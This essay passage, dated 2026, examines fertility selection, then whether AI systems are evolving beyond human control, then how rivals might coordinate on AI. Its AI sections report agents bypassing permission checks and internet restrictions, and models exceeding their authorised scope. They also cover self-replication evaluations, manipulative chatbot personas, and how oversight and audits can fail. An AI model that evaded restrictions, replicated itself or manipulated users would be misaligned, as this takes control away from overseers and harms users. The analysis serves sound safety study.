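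Birth rates have since moved the other way. In an earlier paper, Collins and Oliver Richards had already forecast a rebound, proposing that a then-recent rise in developed countries' fertility was the beginning of a return to above-replacement levels (First Things reprints the abstract in *Fertility Is Going to Go Up*). The American and German figures for 2025 show no such return. The United Nations now puts the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

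The forecast failed, but this is weak evidence against the mechanism. Selection that added 0.3 children per woman per generation would have raised American fertility by about 0.18 children per woman from 2007 to 2025, but fertility fell by about half a child. Selection could have been raising fertility as Collins and Page suppose while something else lowered it by several times as much. They had written that further cultural or environmental change could delay the recovery.

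### Hutterites and Amish

Parents also pass on religions and ways of life, which can make large families more common much faster than genes can. In 2006 the writer Phillip Longman predicted that patriarchal religious families would inherit secular societies through a process like the survival of the fittest.

His case looks strongest for small sects. The Hutterites, who farm communally in North America, traditionally opposed birth control and saw many children as a sign of God's blessing. Bostrom, citing research from 1953, says they averaged nine children per woman. Their families have since shrunk to about half that size, as women have married later and stopped having children sooner. They still have about twice as many children as they need to replace themselves, but the decline shows that even a devout and isolated community can change its habits within two generations.

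The Amish have more than six children per family, according to *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, and grew from about 5,000 in 1920 to 280,000 in 2013. That is a doubling every 16 years, and at that rate they would match today's world population by about 2250. They almost certainly won't, because they would run out of farmland long before then, and because they rely on outsiders for hospitals, customers and defence, which they may not be able to do as a majority.

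Some Amish children leave the community. A group grows only if the average number of daughters per mother, multiplied by the share who stay, is more than 1. With three daughters per mother and 15% leaving, the Amish figure is 3 × 0.85 = 2.55. At that birth rate, two thirds of the children could leave before the group began to shrink. The share of young people who leave has dropped from 18–24% to 10–15%. This may be due to selection, if people inclined to leave have left and fewer children now inherit that inclination, or Amish schools and businesses may have made staying easier.

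Less isolated groups have a much smaller margin. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022) gives the example of a high-fertility group whose mothers average 1.2 daughters, 80% of whom stay in the group. Since 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96, the group shrinks unless it gains converts. The other women in the example average 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom join the high-fertility group. These converts are too few, and in the long run the whole population shrinks by about 1.3% per generation. Anyone who surveyed these women would find that daughters tend to have similar fertility to their mothers, and might wrongly conclude that the population was bound to grow.

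The paper also finds that most high-fertility groups are having fewer children. It covers women born between 1950 and 1989 in 48 mostly developing countries, and the number of children they had by age 30 fell in all but two. In India it fell in all 16 groups the paper defines by region, religion, schooling and whether they live in towns. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but completed family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious fell too, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

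How a rebound in birth rates came about would matter more than whether it happened. If selection favoured people who enjoy children, our descendants would want larger families and have them. By Stanovich's standard, someone who does what she wants on reflection has not sacrificed her own interests to spread her genes, even if her choice also spreads them. It would be worse if the groups that grew were those that kept their members by limiting what girls could learn or whom they could marry.

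### Whether culture can stay ahead

Hanson later came to doubt that selection would reverse the decline soon. In *How Long Will Population Fall?* he finds it suspicious that selection should be about to raise birth rates now, when it did not rescue ancient Greece and Rome or raise birth rates over the last few centuries of decline. The ancient comparison is weak because selection had little to act on if the heritability of family size was as low there as in Denmark before its birth rates fell. The modern comparison is better, since French birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, some eight generations ago, and selection has not restored them.

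A co-author on the 2018 paper replied in the comments that a cultural explanation has to show how culture can keep counteracting a pressure that accumulates. A model that Collins and Page discuss shows one way. An attractive way of life with few children spreads quickly, and then the people who resist it slowly become a larger share of the population. But if new ways of life like this keep appearing, fertility can stay low, because people who resisted one may not resist the next. Collins and Page reply that people in rich countries already have nearly complete control over births, so any further change would have to tempt people who have resisted everything so far. That is a fair point, but they suggest some candidates themselves, including virtual reality so attractive that it changes how much people meet.

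The direction of selection can also reverse. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* found that over thousands of years selection had made the variants that now predict longer schooling more common. In twentieth-century Iceland, selection made them rarer. Schools did not exist for most of the earlier period, so nobody knows which trait selection was acting on then. Selection can also act in opposite directions at the same time. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that it acted on education differently in men and women. Selection would keep favoring the same traits in Bostrom's frozen society, but real societies have changed within two generations.

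Econlib (2006) objected to Longman that technology might overtake this process, because technological change had become faster than demographic change. A forecast for 2200 that assumes 30-year generations and today's ways of having children is therefore of little use. But this objection is less reassuring than the other two, because new technology could speed up reproduction as well as change people's wishes. If minds could copy themselves, as Bostrom imagines, selection that now takes centuries would take days.

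### What would settle the question

Completed family size, which researchers can count once women reach about 45, is a better measure than yearly birth rates for judging whether the exception will last. Yearly rates can't settle the question, because delayed births distort them and a single cultural change can hide decades of selection. Researchers would need to follow completed family size for at least two more generations in countries where contraception has long been universal, and to count immigrants separately. On Collins and Page's figures, selection should add 0.6 of a child over 60 years, which ought to be visible by the end of the century. With a heritability of 0.1, it would add only 0.2, which researchers could easily miss.

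Genetic data could give an earlier answer. Siblings share a home but differ in their genes, so comparing them helps separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. If siblings with certain variants had more children, and those variants became more common from one generation to the next, selection for larger families would be under way even if the average family were still shrinking. If completed family size also began to rise, and rose mainly among people from large families, the lag argument would be right.

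If genetic variants that favor larger families spread for three generations and families stayed small anyway, culture would be offsetting their effect, but only for as long as it kept changing. The best evidence that the human exception is lasting would be that the variants did not spread at all and that groups like the Amish came to have small families too.

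## Are AI systems evolving outside human control? The evidence so far

Müller and his co-authors fear that AI systems will evolve like parasites, while Boudry expects people to keep breeding them like dogs. Both sides accept that AI systems can vary, inherit traits and multiply at different rates, but they disagree about whether selection among these systems is becoming independent of human choice. Researchers have produced all three conditions in laboratory systems built for the purpose. Outside the laboratory, people still choose most of the AI systems that get copied, and nobody has documented a lineage that evolves without human involvement.

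### Variation

AI systems in use already vary widely. Developers release new models every few months, users alter the openly published ones, and businesses write their own instructions for the agents they rent. Nearly all of this variation begins with somebody's decision. Computers copy files exactly, so they rarely introduce the accidental changes that biological evolution depends on.

Hintze (2026) concludes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a language model copying its own file replicates but doesn't evolve, because its copies are all identical.

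Hintze therefore built tiny language models that reproduce less exactly. Each model writes a text, its "genome", from which a computer builds the next model. The model sometimes gets a character wrong, which creates a mutation. In the first lineage he followed, about 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. None of the others could reproduce, because almost any error in program code breaks the program. Selection had working variants to act on only after he designed a genome in which some errors would change a model's settings slightly without breaking it.

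Hintze also found that selection can eliminate variation. In another set of experiments, models copied their own weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, with small random changes. In twelve populations, a mutation disabled the step that made the changes, and the perfect copiers took over because none of their offspring were defective. When he tried to prevent this by barring identical offspring from reproducing, all 80 of the new populations died out. Unlike organisms, software can reduce its mutation rate to zero, and a lineage that does so stops adapting. This offers some reassurance that AI systems won't evolve out of control, but a dangerous program that copied itself perfectly would still be dangerous, and a capable one might change its copies on purpose.

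### Heredity

New models inherit a lot from old ones through shared designs and data. Agents that keep memories and reusable skills add another route for inheritance. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, illustrate this route with two hypothetical coding agents that discover the same way around a permission check. One keeps no record of it, while the other saves it as a skill, scores well with it and uses it again. A later model trained on the second agent's work may pick up the same habit. Agents that store skills do exist. Gong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which one model passed a trait to another through training data that did not visibly contain it.

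Similar failures in several descendants of an AI model don't prove that one passed them to another. Two models may both cheat on tests because one learned from the other's output, or because developers trained both on the same badly designed tests. To tell the difference, investigators need records of which version came from which.

Hintze knew the parentage of all his models, so his evidence is cleaner. One model's genome included text with no function, in which a copying error had turned the word "ever" into "evs." All 20 of that model's children carried the misspelling, as did all 20 offspring of one of those children.

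These models had about a million parameters or fewer and held almost no knowledge beyond their own genomes. Hintze also tested a small commercial model, Qwen3-0.6B, by using it to teach a new model from scratch. After two or three days of training on a single graphics processor, the child could copy the genome almost perfectly, but on standard tests it recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Hintze estimated that producing a hundred better-taught children would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. At present, then, only models with very little knowledge can reproduce this way without a lot of computing. Hintze did not test whether a lineage could get around this limit by copying a model exactly and then training the copy further.

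### Differential reproduction in a simulated market

Pilgrim and colleagues tested whether a market could make AI agents evolve. Each run had 25 rounds, and in each round 20 agents solved the same arithmetic problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their *system prompt*, the standing instructions an agent receives before each task.

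Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. The new agent inherited only a prompt, which a language model wrote by rewording the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, while in the other, mistakes were free but agents paid 1 for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The agents did not know these rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not plan for the market they were in. In a neutral condition without money, two randomly chosen agents dropped out after each round, and reworded copies of other randomly chosen agents replaced them. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

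| Average over ten runs | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left at the end, of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

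The prices explain most of this. Where errors cost 500, an agent that is right a fraction *a* of the time earns on average

100 − 500 × (1 − *a*)

per round, so it makes money only if it is right more than 80% of the time. At 37% it loses 215 a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth round, while at 94% it gains 70. Where tokens cost money, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens. The final populations still used 160 on average, so a typical agent was still losing 60 a round, but it could last until the seventeenth round instead of the fifth.

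Language models calculate better when they write out their working. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens used was 0.82, so selection for short answers produced wrong ones. The surviving prompts show how this happened. Those that survived where errors cost money included advice such as "Double-check your calculations", while one that survived where tokens cost money began "You are a silent calculator".

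The neutral condition shows what rewording does without selection. A language model that rewords a prompt may tend to make it more thorough, which would change the agents even if success didn't affect which ones were copied. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in the neutral condition, which suggests such an effect, but with only ten runs the rise could be chance (*p* = 0.117 after correction for multiple tests). Rewording therefore can't explain why accuracy collapsed where tokens cost money, because if anything it raised accuracy.

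Selection's role is less clear in the market that fined errors. Accuracy there ended significantly higher than in the neutral condition (*p* = 0.041), so selection had some effect. But if the neutral condition's rise of 29 percentage points was real, the same tendency could account for about half of the 57-point rise in the market that fined errors. The true share is probably smaller, because fewer agents went bankrupt in that market and the language model reworded far fewer prompts. Answers also got longer there, but not significantly more than in the neutral condition, so selection may not have been the cause.

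Both sides can cite this experiment. Agents that were bad at arithmetic took over, although nobody wanted them and no agent was trying to save money. But people set the prices, provided the means of copying and paid for wrong answers. This was careless breeding, and a customer who checked the sums would have stopped it. Real businesses do drop unprofitable agents, reuse the instructions of successful ones and pay by the token, and some buy work that they can't easily check. The experiment gives them a reason to worry about quality, but it used one model and one kind of task, so it can't show how often this happens in real markets.

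### What selection kept and what it lost

Hintze's models competed for computing power instead of money. Each of the 100 models in the population had the same amount of computing power for building itself and producing offspring. At the start, about 5.5% of a model's offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations, 92% were, and every model that could still reproduce carried the same two mutations.

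In an earlier trial, he had chosen parents only by how few resources they used to reproduce. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

When Hintze chose offspring by their score in a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, one lineage reached a perfect score in 107 steps. Traits that did not affect selection decayed. Another lineage carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, that gave it no advantage. After 300 steps, copying errors had altered 26 of them, and the model could answer only 84 of the 100 questions about them.

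If larger systems behave similarly, a feral AI could lose its obedience over time simply because obedience made no difference to how many copies the system left, as with the facts.

### Independence from human choice

Hintze's lineages depended on him for nearly everything else. An AI coding agent wrote the first genomes under his supervision. A program he calls "the box" then ran each genome, collected the text for the next one, supplied the computing power and kept the models off the network. Hintze answers that no organism supplies its own environment, and that viruses borrow almost all their machinery from their hosts. This is a good answer to his question of whether such models count as alive, but they still aren't independent of people, because he could switch off the box at any time.

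An independent lineage would have to find computers to run on and keep control of them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described 11 evaluations of the necessary skills in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. The tasks were simplified, and the institute thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

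The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* evaluations test the skills needed for self-replication separately. A model that fails some of them probably can't replicate on its own, but passing them all wouldn't prove that it can. For example, if replication takes four independent steps in a row and a model succeeds at each 60% of the time, it completes all four in 0.6⁴, or about 13%, of its attempts. That rate might still be enough for a program that could keep trying unnoticed.

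*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports a later laboratory result in which models copied themselves onto test machines and the copies then did the same. The models replicated over several generations, but if the copies are exact, there are no differences between them for selection to act on.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative". Only two of the 19 studies reviewed addressed replication, and their findings conflicted. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Uuk and his colleagues add that responsible researchers may never get realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities. For example, the most convincing way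 to prove that a program can survive on the open internet would be to release it there.

In 2026, companies disclosed unsanctioned actions by AI agents, but none of these actions is known to have involved agents that copied themselves and passed changes on to the copies.

### The comparison with computer worms

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, have been spreading since the 1980s. In an exchange with readers of his essay, Boudry called worms and viruses a decades-long natural experiment. They have billions of machines to attack, and some change their form to escape detection, yet they have come nowhere near taking over the internet. One reader pointed out that every processor has an owner who wants it for other purposes, so a feral AI that tried to improve itself would have to steal a lot of computing power without anyone noticing.

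The history of computer worms is good evidence that self-copying software doesn't automatically take over. It is weaker evidence about evolution, because worms hardly evolve. Some change their form, but mostly to disguise the same behaviour, and human authors make the improvements. A worm can still do serious damage without taking over. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected most of the roughly 75,000 machines vulnerable to it within ten minutes, before anyone could respond.

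AI models would be harder to hide than the Slammer worm, which was 376 bytes long. The smallest model that could write a working genome in Hintze's trials has 27 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it takes up about 70 million times as much space as Slammer, and it needs powerful hardware to run. Hintze thinks the covert spread of a current model would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change that.

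But a worm can do only what its author built into it, so it stops spreading once defenders fix the weakness it uses. A capable model might look for another weakness. So the history of worms supports Boudry's confidence about simple programs more than his confidence about intelligent ones.

### Personas that spread through their users

Some chatbot characters may come closer to an evolving lineage than computer worms do. The writer Adele Lopez described them in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025. She had read hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, to find out what chatbots were doing with users who had become deluded. She kept finding similar characters that talked about spirals, which she named "Spiral Personas". She says they persuade their users to do things that promote certain interests, including "awakening" more such personas.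 Users post texts called "seeds" and "spores", which other people can paste into a chatbot. Lopez thinks most cases are parasitic, but that psychosis is the exception and many cases are fairly benign.

If Lopez is right, these personas vary, pass on their character through the texts and spread at different rates. But the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Reading through accounts turns up striking cases but misses people who pasted in a seed and got nothing unusual. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a critical response, still describes her fieldwork as worth taking seriously, and such fieldwork is a reasonable way to start investigating something new.

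Personas can also be similar without one being copied from another. Chatbots that run on the same model might all start talking about spirals whenever a user discusses consciousness with them for long enough. P. F. Jenkins could tell that saddlebacks copied their neighbours because other birds went on to sing one bird's miscopied song. Comparable evidence for personas would be a distinctive mistake in one seed that later appeared only in the personas of people who had used that seed.

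A reader who commented on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that users may think they are giving humanitarian aid to fellow sentient beings, in which case they are acting from misguided altruism and "parasitism" is the wrong word. Both descriptions could be true, since people may copy a text because it arouses pity, much as they copy a chain letter because of its threat. But as the comment makes clear, users are doing the copying, and they can stop posting the texts. Companies can also change the models that produce the personas. By Susan Blackmore's definition, the personas are still memes because people select them, even though machines compose much of the material.

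*Persona Parasitology*, a 2026 follow-up, explores what predictions follow from the comparison with parasites. A parasite that needs an active host to spread does badly if it disables that host too soon. This seems to imply that, if selection is shaping these personas, those that rely on a long relationship with one user should harm that user less than those that spread through a single post. To test this, researchers would need systematic counts of users, posts and harms.

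### Signs of a shift to open selection

Neither higher scores on replication tests nor another escaped agent would show that AI was moving from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario. An escaped agent might leave no descendants, or it might leave only identical copies, a lineage that can't adapt.

Investigators would have stronger evidence if the copies kept multiplying after their developer tried to delete them, on computers whose owners had not agreed to run them. They would also need to find inherited differences that nobody had deliberately introduced, and show that these affected how many copies each version left. For example, a change that made a program slightly harder to detect might arise in one copy, pass to its descendants and become common over the following months.

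Another test is whether AI systems spread against people's wishes. If humans are breeding these systems, versions that users and developers dislike should become rarer. If those versions become more common, something other than the preferences of users and developers must be selecting them. Boudry would point out that a criminal might still want them, so investigators would have to rule out a hidden breeder. A lineage that kept adapting after the police had arrested its operator and seized his machines would be hard to explain as domestication.

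Humans could also lose control of selection inside a company, even if no AI system escaped. Gong and colleagues use the term *loop closure* for the extent to which a system sets its own tasks, obtains its own feedback, and proposes and adopts its own changes without outside intervention. A company could measure part of this by recording the share of changes to its agents that a person examined before they took effect. If that share fell towards zero while unwanted behaviours accumulated across versions, the company would no longer be choosing how its machines developed, even though it still owned them.

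Hintze's results suggest that tiny models, which can be rebuilt in every generation with few resources, can already evolve to do one narrow task, while large models require too many resources to reproduce with useful variation. The first AI lineage to evolve in the wild may therefore not look much like a chatbot, and anyone who monitors only the most capable models could miss it.

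## Can rivals restrain competition, and what does restraint risk?

If an AI lineage began evolving in the wild, no company or country could stop it by switching off its own machines. No single actor could prevent slower dangers alone, either. Firms and armies may hand control to AI systems because their rivals have done so, even if all of them would have preferred to wait. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the researcher Guive Assadi calls this kind of outcome an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

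The definition concerns choice, so an evolutionary future could turn out well. It excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections, and compromises that satisfy nobody completely, because people chose both. Assadi also excludes extinction, although many extinction risks come from the same failure to cooperate. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, from Hear This Idea, he explains that the test is whether people would have chosen the outcome beforehand, because whoever lives in the resulting world will probably approve of it. For example, minds that competition had shaped to love endless work would be content with it, but few people today would pick that future.

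### Farming as a change that nobody chose

Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than foragers did, so their numbers grew, and when the two groups fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Suppose a valley can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers. Even if hunger and disease leave each farmer half as good in a fight as a forager, the farmers together are five times as strong. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming, until nearly everyone farmed.

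Early farmers were worse nourished than foragers and had more diseases. Jared Diamond called the switch to farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody decided on it. Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across continents, so they could not have collectively refused to farm even if they had all wanted to.

The evidence that farming harmed people's health is better than the evidence about what they wanted. Skeletons can show poor growth and bad teeth, but Assadi admits that no one left an account of why they became farmers. Bones can also mislead, since disease takes time to mark them. A skeleton with signs of illness may belong to someone who lived with it for years, while a person who died of an infection within a week leaves clean bones. Some foragers may also have liked having stored food and a settled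 home. The argument holds even so, because it requires only that those who refused to farm could not hold on to good farmland, and foragers did lose almost all of it.

Farming looks better over a longer period. It eventually made cities, writing and modern medicine possible, and most people alive today are richer and live longer than almost anyone before them. Someone who could have foreseen all ten thousand years might have chosen it. But that would have been little consolation to the hundreds of generations who lived on poor diets in between, and the next unchosen change may not turn out as well.

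### Three ways to avoid an evolutionary future

Assadi identifies three conditions that could let people choose instead: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers.

A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that give an advantage but do harm. The growth from bands to nation states suggests that one might eventually form, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. One could also arise by conquest if a single economy suddenly outgrew the rest. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. That seems too high, because Britain's output grew by a factor of about 17 relative to the rest of the world's, and the same factor would take a country from 15% to about 76%. Even that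 might not be enough to conquer rivals with nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its weapons give it far more than a twentieth of the influence.

Coordination doesn't always need a government. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for starting spots and moved to the next spot each day. They policed the system themselves, which was easier because whoever was entitled to a spot could see if another boat was in it.

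States find this harder, even when their leaders are rational. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each 10. If both believe the first country would win 60% of the time, war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the first and 40 − 10 = 30 to the second. Any split that gives the first country between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. But if each believes it would win 70% of the time, each expects 60 from a war, and no division of 100 can give them both that much. Sharing military secrets might correct their beliefs but would also help the enemy.

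Even if the two countries agree on the odds, the first may use its new territory to grow stronger and then demand more. The second may therefore prefer to fight now. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem* because a country cannot guarantee now that it will keep a promise later.

Technology might help with both difficulties. Countries could put large sums in escrow and forfeit them if they cheated, as Jon Hovi and his colleagues have proposed for climate treaties. Rivals might even build robots together to enforce their agreements. Assadi's example of a 2015 programming contest is a good reason for caution about such robots. The contest asked people to write innocent-looking software for nuclear inspections that would secretly help a country cheat. The winning program could make a detector misidentify an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country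 could get credit for dismantling fakes.

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this, because the inner workings of a system like today's may be no clearer to another AI system than human brains are to us.

If defence were much easier than attack, groups wouldn't need to coordinate, because each could live as it liked and ignore its competitors. Before long-distance sailing, the foragers of the Andaman Islands were safe from farmers who could not reach them. In tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies in the same way. But strong defences would protect a dictator just as well as they would protect a peaceful community.

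### A lower bound and its assumption

Assadi turns his three conditions into a calculation. The vertical bar means "given that":

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | neither of these)

For illustration, suppose these probabilities are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least

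0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21

The probabilities have to be conditional because the conditions are related. States that trust one another too little to form a world government may also trust one another too little to keep treaties. The calculation also assumes that humanity survives and stays in control long enough for competition to take effect. A 10% chance that it doesn't lowers the figure to 0.21 × 0.9, or about 0.19. The result is a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition.

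Assadi wants to show how confident a person must be to dismiss the possibility, and he doesn't defend any particular numbers. Someone equally confident in all three safeguards would have to be about 78% sure of each one, given that the others had failed, to bring the bound down to 1%. Few people could justify that much confidence in even one safeguard.

The bound depends on the assumption that competition decides the outcome whenever all three conditions are absent. If competition had only a 50% chance of deciding the outcome in that case, the bound would be 0.105 instead of 0.21.

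One problem is that competition might lead somewhere people would have chosen anyway. In the interview, Assadi says he cares mainly about whether people could choose, not whether they would have liked the result. The assumption is very plausible if an evolutionary future means any future that nobody was able to choose, but the conclusion is then less alarming, because such a future might be good. If it means a future that almost everyone would have rejected, the conclusion is more worrying and the assumption much less certain.

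Competition may also be too weak to determine every outcome. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, and their people suffer more illness and lose work as a result, but no rival has displaced these countries for that reason. Constitutions and religions also last for centuries even when more competitive ones are available. Assadi answers that the wealth of Hanson's dream time protects such practices, and that technology now changes too quickly for selection to spread the institutions best suited to any one stage of it. If growth and invention eventually slow down, that protection will disappear. This is a fair reply for the very long run, but it means that we can infer little about the next century from the bound.

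Finally, modest coordination might be enough if only a few practices are dangerous. Assadi could define "strong" coordination as whatever it takes to stop harmful competition. That would make his assumption almost true by definition, but it would make the 0.6 much harder to estimate, because the estimate would require knowing in advance which agreements would be enough.

### Restraints that have lasted

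Countries have sometimes given up useful things together. Assadi mentions the successful campaign against CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and the similar rules on human cloning in otherwise very different countries. Limits on editing human embryos have also held up fairly well. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had helped create genetically edited babies, scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

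None of these restraints required giving up much. Manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals. A country that edited embryos would have to wait about twenty years for the children to grow up, and would gain little from the edits scientists know how to make today. These cases show that countries can keep agreements when breaking them brings a small or distant reward.

Arms control is a harder test, because the purpose of a weapon is to give its owner an advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The International Atomic Energy Agency helped limit their spread without an army, by helping countries with civilian nuclear power and withholding that help from those it finds to be working on a bomb. But some countries built bombs anyway, and none of the nine seems likely to give theirs up.

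The record on biological weapons is worse. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned them and then ran a huge secret programme. This is partly because a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding, while a germ-weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory.

AI development falls between the two. The data centres that the largest models require are visible in satellite images, but the images don't show what is being trained inside. The rewards for cheating could also be large and come within months. The success against CFCs is therefore weak evidence that companies and states could hold back AI. The nuclear record is a closer comparison, and it suggests that restraint can slow the spread of a powerful technology but may not make its leading owners give it up.

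### The test in AI development

In 2026 AI companies faced a small, fast version of Assadi's problem. No world government controlled them, and a company that stopped could not expect to keep its lead while its rivals continued, so the remaining option was to coordinate.

In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Bostrom had expected countries to abandon costly policies in the same way, before anyone overtook them.

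But later in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. Anthropic announced it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, an agent that OpenAI was training got around a restriction on its internet access, and the company announced a broader pause for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October. In internal tests, that model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

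These decisions count against the idea that competition never lets anyone stop, but they are weaker evidence that a company would stop for long. They followed failures that could have led to lawsuits and lost customers, so self-interest may explain them. A short pause also leaves a company only slightly behind. If rivals double the capability of their systems every four months, by some measure, they improve by about 8% during a two-week pause and eightfold during a year-long one. No leading company has yet made a sacrifice as large as a year-long pause would require.

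In a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. This was the easiest part to promise, because a company can admit evaluators without its rivals' cooperation.

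Competition law may also be an obstacle, since an agreement among rivals to produce less can look like a cartel. The head of the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that shut out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

On 29 September six technology companies signed a one-page agreement at the White House, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They promised to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, have internal teams check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and let an independent committee of the board review the results. The agreement is voluntary and, as Baker Botts notes, has no formal means of enforcement, though President Trump called it "morally binding".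 At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Audits could reduce the information problem by showing whether each company controls its models, although companies that choose their own auditors may not choose the strictest. The agreement does much less to address the commitment problem, because a company can leave it, and even one that keeps every promise can still train new models as fast as it likes.

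The United States and China agreed in September to hold regular discussions of AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, though their interests would not always coincide (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

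Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This promise addresses Hendrycks's example of generals who give weapons more autonomy because the enemy has done so. But neither side could easily verify that the other was keeping it. A software update could remove the human from a decision without changing how the weapon looks, and an officer who has two seconds to approve a target is involved only in a weak sense.

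Neither government has accepted a limit on how quickly its companies develop AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the two countries were also still arguing over American restrictions on advanced chip exports.

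The Cold War offers a more hopeful comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first agreement limiting long-range nuclear weapons nine years later. Discussing accidents may have made it easier to negotiate limits. But nine years could be far too long to wait for limits on AI if it keeps improving at anything like its recent pace.

### The dangers of a single authority

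A power strong enough to end harmful competition could also do great harm. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists the dangers along with the benefits. When one state adopts a ruinous policy, its people can move abroad, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to countries that do better. If a singleton goes wrong, its subjects have nowhere to go and no foreign example to copy. Trying to create one by force could also start a war.

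Stagnation might even help a bad singleton survive. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian government could simply avoid all change without falling behind anyone. Today's dictators have to guess which changes are safe, because a country that avoids all of them becomes weaker than its rivals.

A simple model shows why permanence matters so much. Suppose that a free state has a 5% chance of becoming a tyranny in any century, and that a tyranny has a 50% chance of ending. In a world of many states, the long-run share of tyrannies is

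0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5)

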